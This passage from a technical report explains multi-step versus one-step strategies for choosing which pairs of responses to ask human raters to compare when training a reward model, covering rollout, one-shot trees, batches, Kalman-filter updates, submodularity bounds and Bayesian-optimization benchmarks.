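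Simulation is also slow when observations are numerical. Averaging over h future observations means estimating an h-dimensional integral, and with ordinary random sampling, ten times the precision takes 100 times the samples. Lee and colleagues report that earlier implementations could take hours to suggest a single point. Their method takes seconds because it spreads the samples more evenly, uses the same random numbers for every candidate, and corrects the estimates with simpler acquisition functions whose averages are already known.

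Nwankwo and Bindel (2024), in *Differentiating Policies for Non-Myopic Bayesian Optimization*, show how to compute the gradient of the rollout value, so that a search over a continuous range can follow the gradient toward higher values instead of testing candidates without it. Each simulated step still requires updating the imagined GP and searching separately for the base rule's next choice.

Little of this carries over directly to comparisons. For a short horizon of h comparisons, a planner can sum over all 2^h answer paths, which leaves no sampling error to reduce. If it samples instead, a tiny change to a pair can flip a simulated answer from A to B, so the simulated value jumps and has no useful gradient. Averaging over both answers, weighted by their probabilities, avoids these jumps.

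Lee and colleagues also propose a use of rollout that takes much less computation. The planner simulates several one-step rules from the current posterior and uses whichever does best to choose the next purchase. It simulates only the rules, instead of every possible first pair. With four rules and five purchases in the running example, it computes fewer than a million scores, even if it follows every answer path. However, it can only buy a pair that one of the four rules would have chosen.

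### Optimizing the whole tree at once

In a nested search, the planner has to find the best later purchases again each time it tries a different first one. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by choosing everything in the tree together. Their one-shot method has four steps:

1. Draw the random numbers behind the imagined observations and keep them fixed. Each observation is then the posterior mean plus a fixed multiple of the posterior's spread, so it changes smoothly when the planner moves a point.
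2. Give every node its own variable for the option to evaluate there.
3. Add up the one-step values at all nodes, weighted by the probability of reaching each, and maximize the total over all the variables at once.
4. Evaluate the option at the root and discard the others.

The joint search has the same optimum as the nested one because each future branch has its own variables, so the total is at its best when every branch is. However, a numerical search may stop at a local optimum below the best one, and the number of variables still grows exponentially with the horizon.

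Two further tricks speed up the method. The planner updates its stored matrix calculations after an imagined observation instead of redoing them. With 1,024 observations and 128 imagined ones, this was up to 16 times faster on an ordinary processor. Once the real observation arrives, the planner can also start its next search from the branch whose imagined value was closest, and with comparisons, one of the two branches always matches the answer exactly.

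On a single processor core, one-step expected improvement took 1.2 seconds to choose each point to evaluate. One-shot trees took 7.2 seconds for two steps, 40 for three and 198 for four. An older two-step method with nested searches took 1,949 seconds. The one-shot method avoided most of the computing time that nesting adds, but each step beyond the second still made the search take about five times as long.

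The method can be adapted to comparisons by including both answers in the tree and weighting each by its forecast probability. These weights are never negative, so the argument for a joint search still holds. Wu and Gardner's joint search is the one-step version.

One-shot trees use gradient search, which needs a continuous range of options. They are therefore much better suited to choosing room temperatures or robot settings than language model responses, which form a list of separate items. A developer could search over numerical representations of the responses, but the best point may not correspond to any actual response.

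Jiang and colleagues also tested a simpler tree that simulates only one value at each stage, the posterior mean. Its four-step version took 17.5 seconds and did about as well as the full tree on their test functions. A comparison has no average answer, and using the more likely answer instead would fail in the example with A and B. The more likely first vote is for A, at 65%, and so is the more likely second vote, so the plan would leave out the two votes for B that make the comparison valuable.

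### A batch as a stand-in for a plan

Another shortcut is to plan without adapting later choices to each answer. The planner assumes it must choose all the remaining comparisons as one batch, either after the next answer or immediately. It values the batch as a whole, requests one comparison, and then plans again with the real answer.

The batch's value is never more than the value of the best adaptive plan, because a developer who can adapt could always ignore the answers and buy the same batch. Jiang and colleagues use this to rank the approximations. Choosing a separate batch after each imagined answer gives a value at least as high as choosing a single batch for all answers, and both values are at least as high as the one-step value.

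In the original version of the example with A and B, adapting to the first vote adds little. The batch that compares A and B twice has a value of 0.069. The best adaptive plan also starts with A and B, but switches to the unrelated comparison if the first vote is for A. This raises the value only to 0.075, while the one-step rule reaches 0.01. Most of the benefit of planning comes from taking into account that the two comparisons of A and B are worth more together than separately, which a batch can do.

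How the planner builds the batch matters, though. The running example has 29 million possible batches of two and 76 billion of three. A common way to avoid searching them all is to add one pair at a time, each time taking the pair that adds the most value. In the example with A and B, this greedy method would take the unrelated comparison first and make the same mistake as the one-step rule.

The number of scores or batch values that each method computes before a single purchase in the running example is as follows:

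| Method | Two purchases left | Three purchases left |
|---|---|---|
| One-step rule | 7,680 | 7,680 |
| Full tree | 118 million | 1.8 trillion |
| Rollout of a one-step rule | 118 million | 354 million |
| Rollout from a shortlist of 100 pairs | 1.5 million | 4.6 million |
| Choosing among four one-step rules by simulation | 92,160 | 215,040 |
| Best fixed batch, exhaustive search | 29 million | 76 billion |
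| Fixed batch, built one pair at a time | 15,360 | 23,040 |

These counts slightly understate the computation needed for batches. A batch of k comparisons has 2^k possible sets of answers, and the planner may have to add up the value over all of them.

For continuous options, Jiang and colleagues combined batches with their one-shot search. Looking 12 steps ahead took 15.6 seconds, less than a tenth of the time for a full four-step tree. *Non-Myopic Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Belakaria, Ahmadianshalchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the batch idea to problems with several competing goals, such as two properties of a material. They found the nested version of their calculation intractable even for short horizons and derived two faster approximations. The recursion also requires a single score that adds up over the steps, so they measure how much each observation improves the whole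 set of available trade-offs. A developer who wanted to plan for helpfulness and harmlessness as separate goals would also need such a score.

### Planning before the first question

The methods described so far plan while a rater may be waiting, but a developer could do most of the planning in advance. Boutilier proposed this in 2002 for systems that question a person before deciding on their behalf. The system asks whether the person would prefer a guaranteed outcome to a gamble, such as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst.

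Boutilier's method samples questions and possible beliefs about the person's utilities, then estimates the value of each question from the values of the beliefs it could lead to. It adjusts a function approximator, such as a neural network, toward these estimates. Once trained, the system can choose questions quickly for many starting beliefs.

Even then, the beliefs were hard to represent. In Boutilier's model, an answer splits a bell curve into two truncated pieces with different weights, so the number of pieces doubles with each answer, reaching 1,024 after ten. The system eventually has to approximate them with a simpler mixture. The method also takes a question's value to be the weighted average of its values under the separate pieces. This overestimates the value when the pieces favor different decisions, because the system must decide without knowing which piece is right.

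Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PABBO*, apply modern reinforcement learning to the same idea. They train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on a large number of artificial utility functions. For each function:

- The transformer receives the comparisons so far, the current round and the total budget, and gives every candidate pair a score.
- The training program picks a pair at random, favoring high scores, and the function supplies the answer.
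- The reward in each round is the highest utility among all the options shown so far.
- At the end of the series, the program adjusts the network to make choices that led to high rewards more likely.

The program adds up rewards over the whole series, so the network can learn to choose a comparison that brings a reward only later. A discount factor controls how much later rewards count. Such rewards are rare early in training, so the network also learns to predict the outcomes of comparisons, and at first it is trained only to do this.

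When the network is used, it scores all the pairs, much as a one-step rule would, with no tree to search or posterior to update. On five artificial problems, it chose pairs on average 12 times faster than the fastest GP method. The number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of options, from 32,640 for 256 options to 130,816 for 512.

This approach moves much of the computation to the training stage. Zhang and colleagues' method needs large amounts of training data, and they warn that a task unlike the training functions could cause problems. Each network works only for options with a fixed number of features. A developer of a reward model would need many example reward functions over language model responses, and these would have to resemble real human preferences. The reward used to train the network would also have to change, because Zhang and colleagues reward finding a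 good option early, whereas a developer with a fixed budget cares about how accurate the reward model is at the end.

### What a second imagined answer does to the belief

Wu and Gardner's exact formula for the knowledge gradient requires a normally distributed belief, but the belief becomes skewed after one imagined answer. To use the formula again for the second comparison, a planner has to replace the skewed belief with a normal one.

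The size of the error depends on which bell curve replaces the exact belief. Suppose the gap between responses a and b has mean 0 and variance 9, and the rater noise σ is 1. If a first rater picks a, the exact chance that a second rater also picks a is 86%. The Laplace approximation gives 77%, because it centers its bell curve on the most probable gap, 1.4. The average gap is higher, 2.3, because the belief has a long tail on the positive side. A bell curve with the correct mean and variance gives 85%.

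The Laplace approximation's error grows along the path. Its estimate of the probability that every vote goes to a is about 10% too low after two votes and 19% too low after three, when it gives 32% and the exact probability is 39%. Since the planner multiplies the value of each path by its probability, it would undervalue plans that depend on a run of consistent answers. Matching the mean and variance after each answer gives 39%, the same as the exact probability.

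Researchers have seen the same problem in posteriors from several comparisons. In one example with seven comparisons, *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) found that Laplace's approximation heavily underestimated the mean of the exact posterior at some points. Expectation propagation was also inaccurate in an example with 45 comparisons among 25 points in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020). Both examples are one-dimensional curves, so they show that the errors can be large but not how often they would change a planner's choice.

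A planner could also keep the skew. If it starts from a normal belief, each imagined answer is an inequality, as in Wu and Gardner's derivation, and the probability of a path is the probability that several jointly normal variables are all positive. Fast numerical methods exist for two or three variables. A short plan adds only a few imagined answers, whereas *DT-PBO* describes the exact posterior as computationally intractable for a whole dataset of real ones. The remaining error is then in the starting belief.

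### Imagined answers in a neural reward model

A neural network has no exact formula for learning from one more answer. The developer could retrain it on each imagined answer, but a two-step search in the running example would need 15,360 training runs before a single purchase. At one minute each, they would take almost 11 days. Retraining can also give slightly different results each time, for example because the data arrives in a different order, and these differences could easily hide the effect of one answer.

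Reweighting an ensemble takes far less computation because it requires no training. The developer keeps several reward models and gives each a weight. After an imagined answer, the planner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule for a belief limited to those models. The models can share most of their parameters. For example, the reward model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) has about nine billion parameters, with an ensemble of up to 100 small additions. The system uses the ensemble's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare, and a planner could reweight the same ensemble.

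Reweighting can't produce a reward function that wasn't in the ensemble, and it quickly concentrates the weight on fewer models. Suppose half of 100 models gave the observed vote a 90% chance and the other half gave it 10%. After that vote, the weighted ensemble is only as informative as 61 equally weighted models. After four such answers, each splitting the models in a different way, it is equivalent to about 14. That may be enough for a short plan, but an ensemble of five would be equivalent to about two models after two answers.

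Another approach is to freeze the network and treat only the final layer as uncertain. The reward is then a weighted sum of fixed features, and the linear formulas from optimal design apply. Let sᵢ² and sⱼ² be the variances of the reward gaps for pairs i and j, and c the covariance between these gaps. Imagining an answer about pair i reduces the variance for pair j to

sⱼ² − w·c² / (1 + w·sᵢ²), with w = p(1 − p),

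where p is the forecast for pair i. All the covariances come from one table for the 1,024 responses, about a million numbers. A two-step search of 118 million scores then becomes ordinary arithmetic, which is realistic on current hardware if each score has a simple formula. But when developers train the whole network on the real answers, the features change too, and the plan leaves this out.

### A small belief that updates after every answer

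In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) offer a compromise between updating the whole network and updating only its last layer. A Gaussian belief over every parameter of a large network is impossible to store, because the covariance matrix for seven billion parameters would have 49 quintillion entries. Their method, PreferenceEKF, lets the parameters vary in only 200 directions.

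To find the directions, Zhou and Biyik first train the network briefly on eight comparisons. They save 200 snapshots of its parameters during this training and extract the main directions in which the snapshots differ. Every reward model they consider is the final snapshot plus a combination of these directions. The belief about the combination is a normal distribution with a mean μ of 200 numbers and a 200 × 200 covariance matrix Σ.

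The update comes from the extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the "object" is the set of 200 coordinates and the measurement is a rater's answer. Let y be 1 if the rater picks a and 0 otherwise, and let p be the forecast at the current mean. In a simplified form that treats the answer as a single number, the filter computes:

1. the sensitivity of the forecast to each coordinate, g = p(1 − p)(∇r(a) − ∇r(b))
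2. the expected variance of the measurement, S = gᵀΣg + V, where V is the noise
3. the size of the correction, K = Σg/S
4. the new mean, μ + K(y − p), and the new covariance, Σ − S·KKᵀ.

If the forecast was 90% for a and the rater picks a, the mean barely moves. If the rater picks b, it moves nine times as far in the opposite direction. Before each update, the filter adds a little variance so that new answers can still change the belief.

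The formula for the new covariance doesn't include y, so the planner can compute the covariance once and use it for both imagined answers. In the version that Zhou and Biyik used, the covariance is only approximately the same for both answers, because that version repeats the calculation five times around the updated mean, which depends on y.

The fixed noise V may be a problem because Zhou and Biyik set it to 0.07, while the answer to an evenly matched comparison has a variance of 0.25. The filter's updates therefore assume such answers are much more reliable than they are under the Bradley-Terry model. A planner that used these updates would overestimate how quickly evenly matched comparisons reduce uncertainty. The results were also sensitive to all the noise settings, so a developer would need to tune them before trusting a plan.

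The filter uses only the newest answer, while the methods Zhou and Biyik compared it with retrain on all the data. In runs with 60 queries, the filter took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for a Laplace approximation over the whole network and 780 for a method that samples many versions of the last layer. It was about five times faster than an ensemble of five networks. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the tasks were simulated robots and mazes.

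Zhou and Biyik used the filter with one-step rules, scoring pairs by drawing 100 reward models from the belief and running each one. If a two-step planner did this for all 1,024 responses after each of the 15,360 imagined answers, it would run a network 1.6 billion times before requesting each human comparison. The planner would have to use the linear approximation for scoring as well, which reduces the work to the kind of arithmetic that the last-layer method needs.

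It is also unclear whether the method will work on large language models, as Zhou and Biyik acknowledge. Storing the 200 directions alone would take 2.8 terabytes for a model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes per number. A developer could apply the filter to a small set of added parameters instead, but the directions would still come from a brief early training run and might leave out something that later answers reveal.

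### When planning pays for itself

Planning saves money only if the labels it saves are worth more than the added computation and the cost of keeping raters waiting. Suppose that a one-step rule needs N₁ labels to reach some level of accuracy and a planner needs N₂. Let q be the price of a label, and let k be the planner's extra cost per purchase, including waiting time. Planning breaks even when

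(N₁ − N₂)·q = N₂·k + F,

where F is any fixed cost, such as training a policy in advance. If F is zero, the share of labels that the planner must save is k/(q + k).

Suppose a label costs $1, a two-step search takes two minutes, and the computer costs $3 an hour. The search adds 10 cents per label, so planning has to reduce the number of labels needed by at least 9% to break even. If a rater paid $30 an hour sits idle during the search, that adds another dollar per label, and the required reduction rises to 52%.

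The planner can avoid the wait by working out the best next comparison for each of the two possible answers while the rater considers the current one. This doubles the computing cost to 20 cents, but adds no waiting time if the rater takes at least as long as the search. The planner then has to save 17% of the labels to break even. Preparing ahead works less well with many raters, because ten unanswered comparisons have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, too many for the planner to cover.

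Buying labels in batches spreads the cost of each search over many labels. If one two-minute search chooses 50 comparisons, the computation costs a fifth of a cent per label, and even with one rater idle during the search, the total is only about 2 cents per label. The planner then has to save just over 2% of the labels to break even. But batches also leave less to plan for, because the developer can adapt only between them. A budget of 5,000 labels in batches of 50 has 100 rounds, and even a planner that looks only one round ahead chooses 50 comparisons for their combined value.

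## What mathematics says about the loss from being myopic

Planning ahead can save labels only if the one-step rule wastes some. Theorems limit that waste for certain goals, no matter how the raters answer. No such limit exists for other goals, where a one-step rule can assign zero value to the comparison that matters most.

### Diminishing returns and greedy choice

The theorems need diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the value of having the answers to a set S of comparisons. The function f is submodular if a new comparison i adds at least as much to a small set A as to any larger set B that contains A:

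f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B).

Mutual information has this property when the answers are independent given the reward function r, as the Bradley-Terry and probit models assume. Let Yᵢ be the answer to comparison i, Y_S the answers to all the comparisons in S, and H the entropy. Independence means that

I(r; Y_S) = H(Y_S) − Σ H(Yᵢ | r),

where the sum runs over S. A new comparison therefore adds H(Yᵢ | Y_S) − H(Yᵢ | r). The second term is the same whatever the developer has already asked. The first can only shrink as S grows, because on average extra answers never make Yᵢ harder to predict. If a rater misjudges a response in the same way every time, independence fails and so does this argument.

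Suppose the value f of a set of comparisons is submodular and never falls as the set grows. Then choosing k comparisons greedily, one at a time, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best possible set of k. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, credit this guarantee to Nemhauser and colleagues (1978).

The proof compares the greedy choice with the k members of the best set. Adding all of them to the current set would close the whole gap to the optimum. Because of diminishing returns, their individual contributions add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the initial gap remains, which is 25% for two comparisons, 36% for 50, and never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

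A developer who buys labels in batches can choose comparisons greedily instead of evaluating every possible batch. For a batch of two, greedy selection by mutual information loses at most a quarter of the information the best batch would provide.

The greedy method can still gather less information than it could. Suppose a reward depends on two unknown weights, one for clarity and one for warmth, and raters give numerical answers with a noise variance of 1. The true answer to one question depends only on clarity and has a variance of 10. The true answer to a second depends only on warmth and has the same variance. The true answer to a third depends equally on both and has a variance of 11. The third question gives the most information on its own, 1.79 bits against 1.73 for either of the others, so the greedy method asks it first and has 3.13 bits after two questions. Asking the clarity and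 warmth questions instead would have given 3.46 bits. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) studies models of this type and gives conditions under which greedy information gain is optimal, but notes that it is not optimal in general.

The developer could have known in advance that planning ahead would gain little here. With diminishing returns, two questions can't provide more than twice the information of the best single question, or 3.58 bits in this case, so the greedy pair was certain to have at least 87% of the information in the best pair. This bound can be computed without planning and is often much tighter than the general guarantee.

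### Rules that adapt to the answers

The guarantee for sets compares the greedy choice with the best fixed list, which a planner that adapts to the answers can beat. Golovin and Krause therefore define a stronger property. A goal is adaptive submodular if further answers can never raise the expected benefit of a comparison. If another answer also never lowers the goal's expected value, a one-step rule that adapts to the answers achieves at least 63% of the value of the best adaptive policy, however far ahead that policy plans.

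Some useful goals are adaptive submodular. If raters never err, each answer rules out every reward function that disagrees with it, and the total prior probability of the functions ruled out is one such goal. The one-step rule for this goal, generalized binary search, picks the comparison expected to rule out the most prior probability.

Mutual information with noisy answers does not meet the condition for adaptive policies. In the earlier example, B has a 20% chance of being better than A, and a rater picks the better response 75% of the time. The first vote provides 0.12 bits. If it goes to B, the chance that B is better rises to 43%, and the next vote provides 0.18 bits. If it goes to A, the next vote provides only 0.06 bits. The second vote provides 0.10 bits on average, so returns diminish on average, as the argument for sets requires. But they increase after a vote for B, so the theorem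 about adaptive policies does not apply.

Even where the 63% guarantee holds, a planner could collect 58% more value than a greedy rule from the same budget. The same proof shows that a greedy rule needs up to 3k comparisons to be sure of reaching 95% of the best value that k comparisons can give. In the earlier cost examples, planning had to save between 2% and 52% of the labels to break even, and the guarantee does not rule out savings at either end of that range.

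The guarantees for reaching a fixed goal are looser still. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, quote the best bound known at the time for generalized binary search without noise. Its expected number of questions is at most ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For a full ranking of six responses, with all 720 orders equally likely, the factor is 7.6. Any method needs at least 9.5 comparisons on average, so the bound for this one-step rule is at least 72 comparisons, although there are only 15 pairs to ask about. On a problem of this size, the guarantee is too weak to show whether the rule performs well or badly.

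Without adaptive submodularity, a one-step rule can fall much further short of the optimum. Golovin and Krause prove that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a reasonable fraction of the optimum for such problems in general. The possible shortfall grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates. This result applies to practical planners as well as one-step rules, so a planner with a short horizon has no general guarantee either.

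### Noise and partial goals

Rater errors cause trouble because they add something else to learn. Golovin and colleagues explain this with a case in which exactly one answer is wrong, but nobody knows which. They replace each hypothesis with a group of noise-free copies, one for each possible error. This removes the noise, but the developer wants to know only which group contains the truth. A rule that tries to identify the exact copy wastes questions on finding out which answer was wrong.

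This can waste many questions. Suppose there are 100 equally likely hypotheses, and question i has the answer "yes" only if hypothesis i is true. If the developer wants to know only whether hypothesis 100 is true, asking question 100 is enough. Generalized binary search gives all 100 questions the same score, and it may ask about 50 of them on average before it stops.

Golovin and colleagues show that trying to fix this by measuring information about the groups instead of the copies can fail almost as badly, because questions can be worth more together than separately. Suppose a developer wants to know whether someone's preference for short answers is the same for cooking and coding. The developer can ask for one comparison on each topic, and the four combinations of preferences are equally likely. Either answer alone leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so it provides no information about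 the goal, but both answers together show whether the preferences match.

Their repair, EC², changes the quantity that the one-step rule maximizes. It links every two hypotheses from different groups and weights each link by the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. An answer cuts a link if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. The rule selects the question with the largest expected weight of cut links. The example has four links, and the first answer cuts three, so the first question has a high value even though its answer reveals nothing yet about the match. The weight of cut links is adaptive submodular, and it reaches its maximum exactly when one group remains.

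Golovin and colleagues prove that EC² needs at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum expected number of questions, where p is the probability of the least likely pattern of answers. Their proof relies on a general theorem whose bound contains a single logarithm. The revised version of *Adaptive Submodularity* gives only a squared logarithm for that theorem, so the exact factor is open to doubt. A more basic problem for reward models is that every pattern of answers is possible under the Bradley-Terry model. Fifteen comparisons have 32,768 patterns, so p is at most 1/32,768 and the factor is at least 21.8. Asking all 15 comparisons takes at most 15 times the minimum. The guarantee is therefore useful only when few patterns of error are possible.

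The idea behind the repair is more useful than the bound. EC² is still a one-step rule, but it avoids the mistake because its objective rewards partial progress. In tests to identify which of several economic theories best described a person's financial choices, a fast approximation of EC² typically did better than information gain, uncertainty sampling and the one-step value of information. So when one myopic rule fails, the solution may be a better score instead of a longer horizon.

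Numerical answers can also be worth more together than separately when only part of the reward function matters. Suppose a developer wants to know how much better one response is than another, apart from any effect of length. The quality gap has a variance of 1 and the length effect a variance of 10. Three questions are available:

- A direct question about quality has a noise variance of 6.
- A precise question, with a noise variance of 0.1, measures quality and the length effect combined.
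- An equally precise question measures only the length effect.

The direct question lowers the variance of the quality gap to 0.86, the combined question lowers it to 0.91, and the length question doesn't lower it at all. A one-step rule therefore chooses the direct question, and choosing it twice lowers the variance to 0.75. The two precise questions, combined and length, would together lower it to 0.17. The one-step rule never chooses them, because the direct question remains the best single choice after every answer. It needs about 30 direct questions to match that pair. A two-step planner would choose the pair immediately, as would a one-step rule that scored information about the length effect as well as quality.

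*Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (2017) gives a more favorable long-run result for one-step rules. It analyzes normally distributed signals about one quantity of interest and shows when the one-step rule is optimal from the start or becomes optimal eventually. As data accumulate, the signals provide nearly independent information, so the developer can value each one separately. That result doesn't cover the example above, since its one-step rule never recovers. A developer training a reward model may not reach the long run either, because the model has far more unknown parameters than there are labels.

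### Fixed lists and unknown settings

With numerical observations and a known kernel, the best plan for reducing a Gaussian process's uncertainty is a list of queries fixed in advance. The guarantee for sets therefore means that a one-step rule achieves at least 63% of the mutual information that any planner could obtain with the same number of queries.

This changes if the developer doesn't know the kernel's settings, such as the length-scale (the distance over which the function's values stay similar). *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes* (Krause and Guestrin, 2007) derives a theoretical bound to determine when choosing locations one after another does much better than a fixed design. Its algorithm first explores to learn the settings, then switches to greedy choices once it can verify that they would lose little.

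Hoang, Low and colleagues (2014), in *Nonmyopic ε-Bayes-Optimal Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, planned for both purposes at once. Their planner keeps a belief over several candidate settings and samples a finite number of imagined measurements at each step. They prove that with enough samples, its expected result is within any chosen margin ε of the best possible policy's. The number of samples grows roughly with 1/ε², and the number of imagined situations is (samples × locations) raised to the power of the horizon. With 100 locations, ten samples and three steps, there are a billion situations. Halving ε requires about four times as many samples, and therefore about 64 times as many situations.

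In practice, the planner used a faster search with a short horizon, which had no guarantee. One test had 100 locations on a line and seven candidate length-scales. After five observations, the planner gave 88% probability to the correct length-scale, while a one-step exploration rule gave it 19%, barely above the initial 14%. The one-step rule spread its observations out, but telling the length-scales apart requires some that are close together. Over 20 simulated functions, the planner had a lower prediction error than the alternatives, mainly at small budgets.

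It also did better in a test on 775 road segments in Singapore, but part of that advantage came from a constraint that preference learning doesn't have. A vehicle had to drive from each segment to an adjacent one, so a poor choice limited its next options, whereas a developer can request any comparison at any time.

Neural reward models have something like an unknown length-scale, because they learn from the labels which responses are similar. Comparisons add a second reason to adapt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison between responses whose rewards differ by 3 carries less than a fifth of the Fisher information of one between responses with equal rewards. When a list is written in advance, nobody knows yet which pairs will be lopsided. But a one-step rule also uses each answer to choose the next comparison, so a planner's large advantage over a fixed list may come entirely from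 adapting to the answers rather than from planning ahead.

### A first answer worth nothing

The mathematical case for planning is strongest when the developer wants to make one good choice, as in the earlier trap where switching from A to B took two votes. The normally distributed beliefs of a GP can produce the same trap. Suppose the belief about the gap r(A) − r(B) is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5, and the rater noise has variance 1. Without further information, the developer picks A.

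The forecast probability of a vote for A is 66%. Wu and Gardner's formula gives the expected gap after each possible vote. A vote for A raises it to 0.73. A vote for B lowers it to

0.5 − 1.07 × 0.41 = 0.06,

where 1.07 is the ratio φ(τ)/Φ(−τ) at τ = 0.41, and 0.41 is the variance of 0.5 divided by √1.5. The gap remains positive, so the developer picks A whatever the rater chooses. One comparison is worth exactly zero.

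Two votes for B have a probability of 16.35% and would lower the expected gap to −0.21, so the developer should then switch to B. The expected gain is 0.21 × 0.1635, or about 0.034. A developer who plans two steps needs the second vote only if the first goes to B, so the plan uses 1.34 comparisons on average. It is worthwhile if a comparison costs less than 0.034/1.34, or about 0.025 in units of reward. A developer who looks one step ahead would not buy the first comparison at any price above zero.

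The value of further votes rises unevenly:

| Comparisons of A and B | Expected gain | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | – |

A third vote adds little because two votes for B and one for A leave the expected gap slightly above zero. With four votes, three for B are enough to justify switching to B.

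Economists call this pattern the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity. If one action is clearly the best under current beliefs, a small amount of information can't change those beliefs enough to make another action better, so it has no value. The original result assumed finite numbers of states and signals, and *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2002) extends it to a more general setting.

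The problem is worse with comparisons than with numerical ratings. If the rater reported the gap between A and B as a number, with the same noise, a single report would be worth 0.022, because there is an 11% chance of a number low enough to justify switching. A vote for B reveals only that the number was negative. One-step rules may therefore fail more often with comparisons than experiments on numerical observations suggest.

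*Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) shows that when a developer must divide a budget among many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure them all equally. Suppose the developer has four unrelated choices like the one in the example with A and B, and money for four comparisons. Making one comparison for each choice is worth nothing, while making two for each of two choices is worth 0.068. Moving to the next choice as soon as a vote favors A, and asking again only after a vote for B, is worth more, about 0.083.

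They also proved that the value of information is "eventually concave", meaning that returns diminish once each alternative has enough measurements. The loss from being myopic is thus likely to be largest at intermediate budgets. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik show in the online supplement to *The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs* that with numerical measurements, the knowledge gradient's shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero as the number of measurements grows without limit. This result can fail for comparisons. If the knowledge gradient is exactly zero for every pair, all pairs tie, and the rule may keep choosing one that provides no information.

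*Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, Powell's guide to this research, describes a partial remedy called KG(*) that doesn't need a tree of imagined answers. For each alternative, the rule finds the number of repeated measurements that gives the highest average value per measurement. It then chooses the alternative with the highest such average. According to the guide, the rule works well when the first measurements are worth little.

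If adapted to comparisons, KG(*) would value two votes on A and B at 0.017 each, the highest average for any number of votes. In the earlier example with 7,680 pairs, checking up to ten repetitions of each pair takes 76,800 calculations, compared with 118 million scores for a full two-step search. The rule would also avoid the mistake in the earlier example where B has a 20% chance of being better, because two votes are worth about 0.035 each there and the unrelated comparison is worth only 0.01.

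However, an average doesn't account for how many votes are left. In the version with an 8% chance, three votes are worth 0.021, or 0.007 each, so KG(*) would choose the unrelated comparison, which is worth 0.01. With a budget of three, the remaining two votes would then be worthless. The rule also doesn't account for two different pairs being worth more together than separately. Repeating a comparison helps only if the errors are independent, and asking the same rater twice doesn't ensure that.

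### One decision or thousands

In the example with A and B, the failure comes from the goal. The first vote provides 0.16 bits of mutual information and the second 0.13 on average, so a rule designed to learn the reward gap would request the first vote without planning. The first vote also lowers the expected variance of the gap from 0.50 to 0.40.

A reward model has to support thousands of decisions, and this can restore diminishing returns even if each decision separately has a trap. Suppose that many pairs of responses differ in the same way, with one blunt and the other cautious. One answer about bluntness then shifts the estimated gap by some amount δ in all of them. Most of these decisions stay the same, but the answer reverses those whose estimated gaps were on the other side of zero and smaller than δ. If there are g pairs per unit of estimated gap around zero, evenly distributed,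 the total gain is

∫₀^|δ| g · (|δ| − m) dm = g·δ²/2.

The average of δ² over the possible answers equals the expected reduction in variance. For a large group of related decisions, an answer's value is therefore proportional to how much it is expected to reduce variance, even though the developer cares only about choosing well. With 1,000 pairs per unit and the same belief and noise as in the example with A and B, the first answer is worth 50 units of reward across all the pairs and the second is worth 33. The trap disappears because some decisions are always close enough to a tie for one answer to change them.

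This depends on how widely the reward model generalizes. If each answer affected only one prompt, every prompt would be a separate choice between A and B. A one-step rule that maximized the expected reward of those choices would again assign no value to most first votes.

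## Simulated experiments with numeric observations

The traps in the last section show that planning can help, but not how often it does. Most direct tests of multi-step against one-step rules come from Bayesian optimization, which searches for the best point of a function using few evaluations. A GP represents beliefs about the function, as it does for rewards, but each query returns a number instead of a choice between two options. The usual one-step rule is expected improvement. Researchers often score a search by the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved, so 0 means it never beat its best starting point and 1 means it found the optimum.

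### Gains on hard functions

Jiang and colleagues tested their one-shot trees on nine synthetic functions that earlier researchers had selected for being hard, because planning should matter most there. The functions have two to five inputs. Each method ran 100 times on each function. Each run started with two random evaluations per input, followed by 20 more per input. The table gives the average scores, with separate averages for the two Shekel functions, where planning helped most. BINOCULARS is an older planner that chooses a batch of 12 points and evaluates one of them at random.

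| Method | All nine | Two Shekel functions | Other seven | Seconds per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement (one step) | 0.576 | 0.356 | 0.639 | 1.2 |
| BINOCULARS | 0.677 | 0.501 | 0.728 | 26 |
| Two-step tree | 0.725 | 0.826 | 0.695 | 7.2 |
| Three-step tree | 0.747 | 0.853 | 0.716 | 40 |
| Four-step tree | 0.753 | 0.811 | 0.736 | 198 |
| Four steps, one imagined value per stage | 0.761 | 0.747 | 0.765 | 17.5 |
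| Twelve steps, later points as a batch | 0.763 | 0.833 | 0.743 | 15.6 |

The second step accounts for most of the gain, and the fourth adds only 0.006. Jiang and colleagues say the gain may have flattened because the search didn't find the best plan in the larger trees, or because the longer plans relied too much on an inaccurate model.

The average also depends heavily on the choice of functions. The two Shekel functions account for 70% of the two-step tree's gain. On the other seven, BINOCULARS did better than the two-step and three-step trees. On Eggholder, one of those seven, the two-step tree scored 0.478 and the one-step rule scored 0.627.

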